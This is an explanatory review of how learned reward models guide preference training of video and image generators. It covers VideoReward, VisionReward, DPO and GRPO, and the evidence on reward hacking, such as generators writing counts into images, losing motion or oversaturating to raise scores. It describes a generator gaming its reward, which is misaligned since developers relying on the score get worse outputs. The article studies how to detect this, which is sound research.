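# How learned reward models mislead the preference training of video generators, and the evidence on reward hacking in image and video generation

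## How a generator is trained on a learned reward

Text-to-image and text-to-video generators are neural networks that produce a picture or a clip from a written prompt. Most of their ability comes from pretraining on very large collections of captioned images and videos, which trains them only to resemble that material, whatever its quality. An untuned generator therefore tends towards the "average" web video, with its motion blur, static scenes and careless framing, as Li, Gu and colleagues point out in *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of what developers do to these systems after pretraining. Preference training, the main attempt to do better, tunes the pretrained generator towards outputs that people prefer.

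People are too slow and too expensive to judge every clip in a training run, so developers usually replace them with a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to score images or videos. The generator is then trained further to raise that score. Sometimes the score climbs while the videos get worse, and researchers disagree about why. Some blame the reward model's perception, because it can miss faults in complex scenes. Others blame the human labels it was trained on, and others blame the optimisation, which they think would eventually make any fixed score unreliable. A few would not use learned rewards in training at all. These positions overlap a good deal, and one failed run can fit several of them.

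### From noise to video

Current video generators, usually transformers, work on latents, which are much smaller arrays of numbers than the original videos. An encoder compresses a video in space and time into a latent, and a matching decoder turns latents back into pixels. Li and colleagues note that this compression makes fine temporal detail harder to access, which makes precise control of motion harder in later training.

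To train the generator, developers take the latent x_0 of a real video, draw an array of pure random noise x_1 of the same size, and mix them:

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_1

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean video and at t = 1 it is only noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and an encoding of the prompt, and must predict the velocity v = x_1 − x_0, the straight-line direction from video to noise. Training minimises the squared error of that prediction. This is rectified flow, a common form of flow matching. Older diffusion models predict the added noise instead of the velocity, but the logic is the same. (Some authors number the path the other way round, with the noise at 0.)

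To generate a clip, the model follows the path backwards. It starts from fresh noise at t = 1, predicts the velocity, takes a small step against it, and repeats this for dozens of steps until it reaches t = 0, where the decoder produces the clip. Each prediction depends on the prompt. Training on a reward is harder because the usual procedure is deterministic for a given starting noise, and because the probability that a generator assigns to a finished video is hard to compute.

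### How a reward model is built

VideoReward, which several papers call VideoAlign, is a widely used reward model. To build it, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, used 12 text-to-video systems to generate 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts. They then formed 182,000 pairs, each with two videos made by different systems from the same prompt. Three professional annotators marked each pair "A wins", "B wins" or "tie" separately for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment (how well the video matches the prompt). Another reviewer settled disagreements.

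A small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, learns from these labels and has one output for each of the three qualities. It samples the video at two frames per second. Liu and colleagues placed the outputs for visual and motion quality before the prompt in the input sequence so that the prompt could not influence them. Only the text-alignment output has access to both the video and the prompt.

Turning pairwise verdicts into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the reward model gives videos A and B the scores r_A and r_B, then

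P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A's score is higher by 1, A should win about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 raises that to 95%, a gap of 0.1 gives 52%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the annotators' actual verdicts. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores have no natural zero, and a 2 on its own doesn't show whether a video is good.

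Annotators also gave each video a mark from 1 to 5, so Liu and colleagues could compare the two kinds of supervision on the same material. The pairwise version was the more accurate at every size of training set, probably because people can tell apart two videos to which they would give the same mark. The plain Bradley-Terry model has a weakness of its own, though. It has no place for ties, and the researchers found that it often assigned sizeable gaps to pairs that annotators had called equal. VideoReward therefore uses an extension with a tie parameter θ, set to 5:

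P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + θ · e^(r_B))

The probability that B wins comes from the same formula with the two scores swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. If the scores are equal, the probability of a tie is two in three. If A's score is higher by 1, A wins in about 35% of cases, B wins in 7%, and the rest are ties. The finished model picked the annotators' winner in roughly 74% of untied pairs on a benchmark of newer videos.

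VisionReward takes the judgement apart instead. For videos, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, wrote 64 yes/no questions grouped under nine dimensions, had annotators answer them for 33,000 videos, and fine-tuned a vision-language model on the roughly two million answers. The reward is a weighted count of the questions that the model answers with "yes":

The reward is a weighted sum of 64 yes-or-no answers, R = w_1 · x_1 + w_2 · x_2 + … + w_64 · x_64, where x_i is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and w_i is the weight on that answer.

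The weights come from a logistic regression on 1,795 pairs of videos for which people had stated an overall preference. This regression is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with R in place of a score computed inside a network, so the two designs differ more in what an outsider can inspect than in their statistics. With VisionReward, anyone can look up which answers changed a score and by how much. Because the questions are fixed in advance, a fault that none of them covers cannot lower the score directly.

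### Four routes from the score to the generator

Most methods start from one objective. The generator should earn a high expected reward without straying far from its pretrained version, the reference:

maximise E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

Here c is the prompt, p_θ is the generator being trained, p_ref is the reference, and KL measures how far p_θ has moved from p_ref. A larger β keeps the generator closer to where it began. When r is a weighted sum of several scores, it is called a composite reward. Liu and colleagues, for instance, average VideoReward's three outputs. In theory, the objective has an exact solution, a generator that produces each video with its probability under p_ref multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. In practice, training methods try to approximate this solution.

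**Gradients through the denoising steps.** A reward model is a differentiable network, so we can compute how each number in the latent would have to change to raise the score, and carry that gradient back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights. This is the most direct route, but it needs a lot of memory. According to Liu and colleagues, a reward model based on a vision-language model and a large video decoder do not fit together on existing GPU set-ups without special engineering. IPRO, a method that Li and colleagues describe for keeping faces constant, saves memory by passing the gradient through only the final denoising steps. Training the reward model on latents also saves memory, because the decoder is no longer needed to calculate the reward.

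**Reward-weighted fine-tuning** trains the generator again in the ordinary way, but on scored videos and with each video's loss multiplied by e^r, where r is its reward score. A video that scores one point higher than another counts about 2.7 times as much. The method is simple but rather weak, because it gives bad videos less weight without pushing the generator away from them. It had little effect in Liu and colleagues' experiments. On prompts from the VBench test suite, VideoReward scored the tuned generator higher than the untuned one for visual quality in 52% of comparisons, compared with 93% for their version of DPO.

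**DPO.** Direct preference optimisation trains on preference pairs and needs no explicit reward in its loss. For a winning video x_w and a losing video x_l under prompt c, the loss is

L = −log sigmoid( β · [ log(p_θ(x_w|c) / p_ref(x_w|c)) − log(p_θ(x_l|c) / p_ref(x_l|c)) ] )

This is Bradley-Terry once more. The role of the score falls to β times the log-ratio, that is, to how much more probable the video has become under the tuned generator than it was under the reference. For diffusion models those probabilities are out of reach, so the diffusion form replaces them with prediction errors. Developers add noise to both videos, let the tuned generator and the reference each predict that noise, and compare:

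Δ = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(x_t, t)‖²

L = −log sigmoid( −(β/2) · (Δ_w − Δ_l) )

The term Δ is negative when the tuned generator predicts the noise in a video better than the reference does. Flow-matching models predict velocities instead of noise. The loss falls when the generator's predictions improve on winners relative to losers, so it can fall even if they get worse on both, as long as they get worse faster on the losers. Liu and colleagues report that long training with DPO badly damaged their generator even as particular scores improved. They limited the damage by updating only a small set of added weights.

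A reward model can still influence training when the formula contains no reward. In many video experiments, including those by Xu and colleagues, the reward model chooses the winner in each pair of videos, so its errors enter training through the labels. Xu and colleagues try to limit this by keeping a pair only if the winner scores at least as high as the loser on every dimension of VisionReward.

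**GRPO.** Group relative policy optimisation came to visual generation from language models in 2025, and Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, already count more than 200 papers in the line that followed. For each prompt the generator produces a group of outputs, the reward model scores them, and each output receives an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

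Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so, and clips the change to limit the size of each update. Suppose seven of eight videos score 0.50 and one scores 0.90. The high scorer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. If the high scorer had scored 0.504 instead, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. Li and colleagues give a version that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a small gap produces a small update.

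A deterministic generator offers too little variation for such comparisons, so the method adds random noise at the denoising steps. Only the finished video receives a reward, and standard GRPO assigns the same advantage to every step, including early steps that settle the layout and late ones that settle detail. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes reward hacking in diffusion models largely to this uniform credit. Uniform credit may contribute, but it cannot explain failures under DPO, which does not assign credit this way.

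### Weak feedback, misleading feedback and reward hacking

Feedback is weak when the scores barely separate better outputs from worse ones. A reward model that scores a good video only 0.1 above a broken one ranks them correctly but provides almost no signal. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in a group, it scales up small gaps like this one, along with any noise in the scores.

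Feedback is misleading when it ranks the worse output higher. *McSc* (2025) describes the typical case for video, in which automatic judges can put so much weight on how clean the still frames are that a clip with little movement beats a livelier one with small blemishes. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026), a motion-quality scorer agreed with the majority of human viewers on only 23% of comparisons that involved tampered motion. The test had only 100 trials, drawn from 30 source videos, but a result so far below the 50% expected from guessing points to a bias rather than noise.

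Reward hacking occurs when the reward used in training rises while the quality it is meant to measure stagnates or falls. Some definitions in the literature are stricter than others. Li and colleagues apply the term whenever the score improves without a proportional gain in quality, which would include many runs that most people would call successful. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) defines it by its mechanism, the use of shortcut patterns that raise the target reward but degrade aspects of the image that the reward does not measure. Liu and colleagues reserve it for a marked decline that human viewers notice but the reward model does not detect.

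Liu and colleagues' own experiments include a borderline case of reward hacking. Deriving DPO directly for flow matching makes β shrink towards zero at high noise levels. A generator trained that way beat its untuned version on VideoReward's visual quality score in 88% of comparisons and on motion quality in 91%, but on text alignment in only 28%, where no change would give 50%. Its VBench total fell from 83.2 to 80.9. Holding β constant removed most of the problem, with win rates of 91% on visual quality, 81% on motion quality and 68% on text alignment. Liu and colleagues call the first run reward hacking, and the fall on VBench supports them, although VideoReward's own text alignment score showed part of the damage. The case also bears on their explanation that VideoReward can be hacked because its score is differentiable, since the failure occurred under DPO, which never differentiates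 the score.

Misleading feedback is different from reward hacking, though the two are easily confused. On a fixed set of videos, a scoring error has a limited effect. If a reward model overrates a fault that appears in one video in a hundred, its accuracy falls by about a percentage point at most. Training, however, changes which videos the generator produces. Suppose that the eighth video in the group above scored 0.90 because the reward model scored a fault as quality. That video would receive by far the largest advantage, and the next groups would contain more videos like it. In the exact solution of the shared objective, with β at 0.1, overrating a video by half a point makes it about 150 times as probable, before rescaling, as it would be with a correct score. A rare scoring error can therefore become the generator's usual output, and accuracy on a fixed test set gives little warning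 of this.

*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling* measured the bias in scoring, then optimised a video model, UniVideo, against a composite reward. Movement fell by 55% when latents were optimised directly and by 61% when the model was fine-tuned, while a standard measure of agreement with the text went up. The paper uses the term "motion collapse" for this loss of movement in exchange for reward. A plausible reason, given in *Aligning Human Sense* (2026), is that a generator in training avoids penalties for local flaws by settling on low-risk outputs, which have little movement.

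*CoRe* (2026) tracked a generator as it trained against a frozen reward model that scores latents. Over 1,000 steps the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, but video quality fell, although the training included an ordinary loss to keep the generator close to real video. Imaging quality, a VBench measure of blur, noise and similar distortions, fell from 67.9 to 64.2, and the VBench measure of movement fell from 68.1 to 27.8. Halfway through, the reward model scored generated latents at 0.753 and real ones at 0.554.

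### What the test suites measure

A claim of reward hacking has to be checked against a measure other than the reward used in training. Human judgments are the best measure, but they are expensive, so most papers rely on automatic test suites. *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) splits video quality into 16 dimensions, with around 100 prompts for each. Some dimensions cover the look of single frames, some cover consistency over time, and the rest cover the match with the prompt, such as whether the right objects appear in the right colours and places. Each dimension has its own scoring tool. For example, the tool for subject consistency compares image features of the subject across frames. *Dynamic-in-Few-Step* (2026) still reports all 16 dimensions and their total.

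Dynamic degree is the VBench dimension that matters most for preference training. Huang and colleagues added it because a completely static video can do well on the other temporal dimensions, since nothing flickers and no face changes. It uses an optical-flow network called RAFT to estimate how far pixels travel between frames, so it measures only the amount of movement. A shaking camera or a limb that melts into the background also displaces pixels, so a high dynamic degree does not prove that the motion is good. A moderate fall may even be an improvement if the lost movement was jitter, but a fall from 68 to 28 is harder to explain that way.

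By 2025 the strongest generators were approaching the ceiling on many VBench dimensions. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *VBench-2.0* that the older suite covers only "superficial faithfulness", or whether a video looks convincing. Their new suite tests whether the video makes sense. Its 18 dimensions fall under human fidelity, controllability, creativity, physics and commonsense. For most dimensions, a vision-language model either answers questions about the video or writes a description, which a language model checks against the prompt. Specialist detectors look for flaws such as deformed hands. Each team checked its suite against human preferences on every dimension.

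These measures are also proxies, and they can miss the same flaws as the rewards they are supposed to check. VBench-2.0, VideoReward and VisionReward all rely on vision-language models. In *RealDPO*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a generated clip of a person with real footage of the same scene. They found that neither VisionReward nor VBench's human-action score could properly assess the quality of the movement, though both could detect whether the right action was taking place. The proxies can also contradict each other. In the successful DPO run of Liu and colleagues, VideoReward scored the tuned generator higher on visual quality in 93% of comparisons on VBench's prompts, while VBench's quality score fell from 84.4 to 84.2. Human viewers, judging on a different set of prompts, preferred the tuned generator.

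## What reward hacking looks like in image generation

Researchers studied reward hacking in image generators before video generators. In an early example, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) used DDPO, the reinforcement learning method they introduced in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, to tune the image generator Stable Diffusion on several automatic rewards. For the prompt-matching reward, a vision-language model called LLaVA generated a short description of each image, and a text metric called BERTScore measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description contained. On prompts of the form "n animals", the tuned generator began to write the number into the picture. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". The lettering was enough to get the requested number into LLaVA's description, so the reward rose although the count was wrong.

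The turtles show that training can lead a generator to exploit a weakness in whatever model scores its images. Here, the weakness is a known tendency of vision-language models to treat words written in an image as evidence of what the image shows. The example doesn't show a fault in a preference reward model, because LLaVA is a general vision-language model that was not trained on human preferences between images.

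Two other rewards in the same experiments failed differently. When Black and colleagues rewarded images for being hard to compress as JPEG files, the generator eventually produced only high-frequency noise. The score was accurate, since noise does make large files. The other reward was the LAION aesthetics predictor, a linear model fitted to 176,000 human ratings. The highest-rated images were mostly artworks, and under this reward a generator that had produced natural-looking animals produced artistic drawings instead. Whether that counts as hacking depends on what the developer wanted, because the raters did like art.

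Nearly all the images from models tuned on LLaVA's descriptions also became more cartoon-like, although nothing in the reward specified that style. Black and colleagues suggest that pictures of animals washing dishes may be drawings more often than photographs in the pretraining data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. They took their sample images from the last checkpoint before each model began to deteriorate, which they chose by hand, so most of the published pictures show the method at its best.

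### One generator, three rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared rewards more systematically in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same image generator, Janus-Pro, on one reward at a time, with the same prompts, for about 3,000 steps. The first reward was HPS, a preference reward model. It is a version of CLIP, a network that relates images to text, fine-tuned on human choices between images. The second reward depended on whether Grounding DINO, an object detector, found the objects named in the prompt. The third was ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

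The researchers tracked eight scores during training, including the three rewards. HPS, PickScore (another preference model based on CLIP), Aesthetic Score (closely related to the predictor in the DDPO experiments) and DeQA measure appeal or image quality. Grounding DINO, ORM and VQAScore measure how well the image matches the prompt, and UnifiedReward measures both.

Each run mostly improved the scores that resembled its own reward. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised that reward while HPS, Aesthetic Score and DeQA fell. Training on HPS raised HPS and Aesthetic Score while Grounding DINO and ORM scores fell. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward.

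The changes in the images fit these curves. Training on HPS first produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, then oversaturated pictures with less accurate and less well-placed objects. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced simple scenes with the requested object in the middle, which are easy for a detector to score but less varied and less realistic. The HPS run was also the least stable. Hong and colleagues plot only its first 1,200 steps because its scores began to collapse shortly afterwards, but they plot the other runs for longer.

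Hong and colleagues found broken objects under every reward. Tennis rackets bent in impossible ways, limbs appeared twice, and in one image a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO made training steadier but did not remove these faults. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in 3D generation, where objects have several front faces. The reward scores 2D views, so it does not penalize a second face on the back of a head.

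### Testing the rewards on broken objects

If a reward gives broken objects low scores, training on it should make them rarer. Hong and colleagues therefore collected 202 human-labelled pairs of images, each with one clean and one visibly flawed image for the same prompt, and scored them with eight existing rewards. A reward earned 1 point for a pair if the clean image scored higher, half a point for a tie, and nothing otherwise. Its accuracy is the average over all pairs.

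| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

Under this rule, random guessing and a reward that gave every image the same score would both get about 0.5. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't distinguish wrong scores from tied ones, a difference that matters for training. UnifiedReward's 0.65 is (86 + 46) / 202, from 86 correct pairs and half credit for 92 ties. On the 110 pairs where its scores differed, it scored the clean image higher 78% of the time. Grounding DINO also scored the clean image higher in 78% of its untied pairs, and ORM did so in 74%, but each tied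 on at least 143 of the 202 pairs. These three rewards give weak feedback on broken objects because they often score both images the same, though they are usually right when the scores differ.

HPS never tied, but its choices were close to random. This can do more harm than a tie, because GRPO scales up small gaps between scores, so any difference pushes the generator in some direction. In this test, that direction had almost nothing to do with whether the objects were intact. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA, a measure of image quality, did worse than guessing. With 202 pairs, chance alone would rarely produce an accuracy below 0.43, so both probably give misleading feedback on this kind of fault.

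The test is limited because the two images in each pair are separate pictures, which differ in colours and layout as well as in the flaw. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290, and ORM gave them 0.60 and 1.00. The flawed picture may have shown the requested arrangement more clearly. Low accuracy therefore means that damage to an object does not reliably outweigh everything else that affects the score, but the network may still detect the damage.

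### Did the images get worse overall?

Hong and colleagues' benchmark results do not support the idea that training on a single reward steadily ruins a generator, despite the falling curves and broken limbs. They tested tuned versions of Janus-Pro, at about one billion and seven billion parameters, on a benchmark called WISE. Its prompts require some knowledge of the world, such as a request for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, scores each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality.

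| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetic, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2420 | 0.3550 | 0.3790 | 0.4340 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 |
| HPS | 0.2960 | 0.4515 | 0.6115 | 0.4160 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.2905 | 0.4100 | 0.4395 | 0.4445 | 0.5170 | 0.5435 |
| ORM | 0.3210 | 0.4750 | 0.5060 | 0.4420 | 0.5800 | 0.5975 |

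On the smaller model, training with each reward improved every score. HPS training raised judged realism from 0.355 to 0.4515, although HPS is criticized for making images unrealistic. It also raised consistency with the prompt, whereas the scores from Grounding DINO and ORM had fallen during the same kind of training. A collapsed generator is unlikely to score this well, so the HPS figures presumably come from a checkpoint before the collapse.

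In the larger model, by contrast, HPS training lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.4745 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416, while the aesthetic score rose by a tenth. This fits the definition of reward hacking much better than the smaller model's results do. On a second benchmark that Hong and colleagues used, which has its own fine-tuned judges, HPS training also improved the smaller model and slightly harmed the larger one. They write that the larger model's results mirror the smaller one's, which is true of the gains from the extra artifact reward they propose but not of HPS training alone.

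One possible reason the same reward helped one generator and hurt the other is that the smaller model had more room to improve. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of image inpainting (filling in missing parts of a picture), found that HPSv2, a version of HPS, favours bright light, rich detail and vivid colour. This bias suited a generator whose images were plain, but a generator with vibrant output did better with PickScore, which has the opposite bias. A push towards colour and detail may likewise have improved the weaker Janus-Pro's images but made the stronger one's excessively vivid and detailed. This is a guess that Hong and colleagues did not test.

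Broken objects may have been present before training began. On EvalAlign, a benchmark that scores how faithful images are to reality, the untuned small model scored 0.764. After training on HPS, Grounding DINO or ORM alone, it scored 0.757, 0.783 and 0.756 respectively, and the changes on the large model were also small. Adding the artifact reward to HPS raised the small model's score to 0.930, so the benchmark can register much larger changes. Training on a single reward therefore seems to have left most of the structural faults unchanged. This is still a failure of the rewards, but it is less serious than if the generator had learned to produce broken objects because they scored well.

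The evidence from Hong and colleagues is thus strongest for blind spots in the rewards and for the late collapse under HPS, and weaker for a general decline. *HPSv3* (2025), which introduced a successor to HPS, also reports that image generators trained with GRPO on any of four preference models produced better-looking pictures, though it bases this on sample images. It finds less hacking with its own model.

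### The same patterns in diffusion models

Janus-Pro generates an image as a sequence of discrete tokens, so an early mistake may affect everything after it. This might explain some of its failures, but probably not the changes in style and composition, because diffusion models, which don't generate images this way, show similar changes. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that training on preference rewards often collapses into recurring styles, colours or templates. It also reports that training only on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check for the requested objects, produced simplified scenes with missing backgrounds. These results are close to those of training Janus-Pro on HPS and Grounding DINO. *GARDO* (2025) reports that training with a version of GRPO for flow-matching models on a reward for legible text raised the text score but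 lowered image quality.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, report two more patterns, from a reward model built on a diffusion model. Their model, DiNa-LRM, adds a small network to the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to turn the generator's internal features into a score. They trained it on about 800,000 preference pairs, and it scores latents directly, with some noise added. It predicts human preferences reasonably well, picking the preferred image in 71.5% of pairs when averaged over four datasets, compared with 69.5% for PickScore and 74.8% for the model introduced in *HPSv3*.

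The researchers then tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against this reward with a fast version of GRPO, using groups of 18 images. By step 780, people were appearing in images even when the prompt did not mention any. Prompts that did not specify a realistic style increasingly produced anime or illustrations. Liu, Yang and colleagues attribute the added people to higher reward scores for images that contain them. They give examples of both patterns but do not count how often either occurs.

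Liu, Yang and colleagues also warn that a reward model working on latents may give too little weight to pixel-level artifacts. This concern is sensible, but it does not explain an unrequested person or a change to anime, which are large features of an image. The researchers noticed that the model tended to score an attractive image with small departures from the prompt above a plainer image that followed it exactly. The drift towards illustration resembles a result from the DDPO experiments, which used a different reward and a much older generator, though the two cases may have different causes.

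### What a held-out metric can reveal

Most of these failures are obvious in the final images. To notice them earlier, developers usually keep a second score out of training and track it alongside the reward. Liu, Yang and colleagues call the reward used in training the "proxy score" and the held-out score, PickScore, the "golden score". In a short 150-step run that passed gradients through the denoising process, both scores rose and the researchers saw no obvious hacking. In the longer GRPO run, PickScore first rose with the reward and then stalled or fell. Penalizing movement away from the original generator and limiting the size of each update delayed this.

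A simplified model shows why the method can work. Suppose that each score is the sum of an image's real quality q and an error of its own:

trained reward = q + b

held-out score = q + b′

Training may raise the reward by increasing image quality, q, or the reward model's error, b. If b is unrelated to the held-out scorer's error, b′, increasing b leaves b′ roughly unchanged, so the held-out score follows quality. When the reward keeps rising and the held-out score falls, the gain probably came from b. Black and colleagues saw a small example of this when they trained a generator on ImageReward and checked its images with the LAION aesthetics predictor. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score had begun to drop by 25,000 reward evaluations.

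Checking a run with a held-out reward model fails if that model's errors are related to those of the model used for training. If Hong and colleagues had trained on HPS and held out only Aesthetic Score, the run would have looked successful because both scores rose, even though the scores for matching the prompt were falling. Both models are built on CLIP and give higher scores to visually appealing images, and neither reliably gave lower scores to broken objects in the test with 202 pairs.

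Reward models with opposite biases can instead produce a false sign of reward hacking. *Follow-Your-Preference++* reports that HPSv2 favours vivid, detailed images, while PickScore favours dim light, simple composition and muted colours. If a generator trained on HPSv2 becomes more colourful, its PickScore may fall even if people would find the new images just as good. A falling PickScore is a reason to inspect the images, as Liu, Yang and colleagues did, but it is not enough to show reward hacking.

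A held-out metric may also measure nearly the same thing as the reward. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) tuned generators on GenEval and found that CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its text, rose as well, while PickScore slipped late in training. The paper takes the rise in CLIPScore as evidence that the gain on GenEval was not reward hacking. The rise supports the claim that the images matched their prompts better, but it is weak evidence about their appearance, which a reward for easily detected objects would be expected to harm. The paper links the fall in PickScore to GenEval's bias towards simple, unambiguous images.

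Metrics that score one image at a time cannot detect a loss of diversity across images. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures diversity by generating 64 images for each prompt and comparing them with a perceptual distance designed to agree with human judgements of similarity. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was tuned on GenEval with RAM, which trains the generator on its own images and weights each one by its advantage. With the weakest penalty for departing from the original generator, the GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, while diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.163. ImageReward, which was not used in training, rose from 0.840 to 1.151, and PickScore did not change, even though the generator was producing almost the same picture again and again.

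Changing the prompts can expose some problems that changing the metric misses. AWM, another method that Passaro and colleagues tested, reduced diversity further, to 0.095, yet its output still had a higher ImageReward score than the original model's on GenEval prompts. On DrawBench, a separate set of prompts, the ImageReward score fell from 0.859 to 0.573. No other method in the comparison showed a fall that large, so new prompts help only in some cases.

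Passaro and colleagues therefore judge reward hacking by diversity and by drift, the distance between the tuned generator's images and the original generator's images for the same prompt. Neither measure depends on a model of human preference, so neither inherits such a model's bias towards colour or people. But drift also increases when a generator improves. If the original often draws the wrong number of objects, tuning it to draw the right number increases drift, and the distance does not show which generator is better.

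## The view that reward models cannot see what goes wrong in complex scenes

In the image experiments, HPS scored broken objects about as highly as intact ones, which suggests a simple explanation for reward hacking. A reward model cannot penalize a fault it does not detect, so training on its score does nothing to remove the fault. Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *IsoVRBench* that a video generator improves only in the properties its reward model can detect.

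The argument is stronger for video than for still images. A clip of two people passing a cup involves hands, an object, a moment of contact and an order of events, and any of these can go wrong for half a second while every frame looks fine. If poor perception is the main problem, reward models should fail on differences that people notice at once, even when the two videos are otherwise alike.

### How a fault can drop out of the score

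Some faults fall between the frames that the reward model receives. The clips in IsoVRBench last 5.1 seconds and have 81 frames. PickScore samples 6 frames from each clip, UnifiedReward samples 8 and VideoReward samples 10. At eight frames per clip, the samples are about 0.6 seconds apart, so they can miss the disappearance of a cup that vanishes from one hand and reappears in another a third of a second later. Other models use more frames. VisionReward takes 24, and VideoScore, another video reward model, takes 48. *WorldPhy* (2026), a test of judges on robot videos, supplies five frames per second, up to a total of 128.

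Information about other faults may be lost inside the network, because many reward models were trained on still images or built on networks that recognise content much better than movement. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* trained a simple classifier on a reward model's internal features. The classifier separated normal clips from frozen ones with 96% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 53% when the altered clips held every second frame, a change that viewers disliked in 96% of votes. A more complex classifier might have found information that this one missed.

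*OnlineVPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) made an early case against using image rewards for video. Various generators produced eight videos for each of about 100 prompts, and trained annotators picked the best of each eight. Four image reward models and VideoScore then ranked the same videos. VideoScore ranked the annotators' choice first in 41.4% of cases, compared with 24.6% for HPSv2, 15.1% for MPS (another image preference model), 14.3% for ImageReward, and 12.5% for the LAION aesthetics predictor, which is no better than guessing. The image models placed the chosen video in the top half in 77% to 80% of cases, where guessing would give 50%, so they could apparently reject poor videos even though they seldom found the best one.

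Zhang and colleagues also tuned a generator, OpenSora, on several of these rewards. VideoScore raised VBench's subject consistency from 95.4 to 97.6 and its aesthetic quality from 52.7 to 55.4. With the image rewards, subject consistency ended between 95.0 and 96.3, and aesthetic quality fell slightly. VideoScore did not increase movement, with dynamic degree going from 44 to 43. With the image rewards, it ended between 40 and 46. *Reward-Forcing* (2026) found a larger loss of movement when it applied ImageReward to randomly chosen frames instead of only the last frame, with the amount of motion dropping by more than 10 percentage points. The paper attributes this to single-frame rewards favouring static detail over coherent motion.

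A fault can also lower the score only slightly, because one number covers the whole scene. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) mapped which parts of a video most influenced VideoReward's score. The influence was spread widely and often missed the region where the video departed from the prompt. In the same paper, tuning a generator on a single prompt for 100 steps with VideoReward or PickScore changed the style or distorted the picture, but the video still matched the prompt poorly.

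The single number only partly explains those maps. Asking an untuned vision-language model a yes/no question about whether the video matched the prompt also gives a single number, but that number's influence was more concentrated on the right regions. *Diffusion-DRF* suggests that fine-tuning a general model into a narrow scorer weakens its understanding of video. The maps are examples from a paper that proposes a rival method, and the difference between them barely affected training results. The best checkpoint scored 53.6 on VBench-2.0 with VideoReward and 53.7 with the yes/no question, up from 53.0 before training. Such maps also matter mainly when training passes gradients through the reward model, which GRPO and DPO don't do.

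### A failed hand-over, with invented numbers

When GRPO or DPO uses a single score, a small improvement everywhere can outweigh a serious fault in one place. Suppose the prompt asks for a woman handing a cup to a man in a kitchen. In video A, the handover works but the room is dim. In video B, the room is bright, but the cup jumps from her hand to his without crossing the space between them. The scores below are invented, and the total is the average of the three.

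| | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hand-over works, dim room | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B: cup jumps, bright room | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The motion score correctly ranks A higher, but the fault lowers B's score by only 0.15 because most of the clip moves normally. The lighting affects every frame and adds 0.40 to B's visual score, so B gets the higher total. In a GRPO group with four videos like A and four like B, every B would receive an advantage of +1 and every A an advantage of −1, even though the totals differ by only 0.08. The generator would learn to light the room well but not to fix the hand-over.

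In this example the reward model does detect the fault. Tripling the weight of the motion score would put A narrowly ahead. Low accuracy on ordinary pairs of videos therefore cannot show whether a reward model missed a fault or gave it too little weight.

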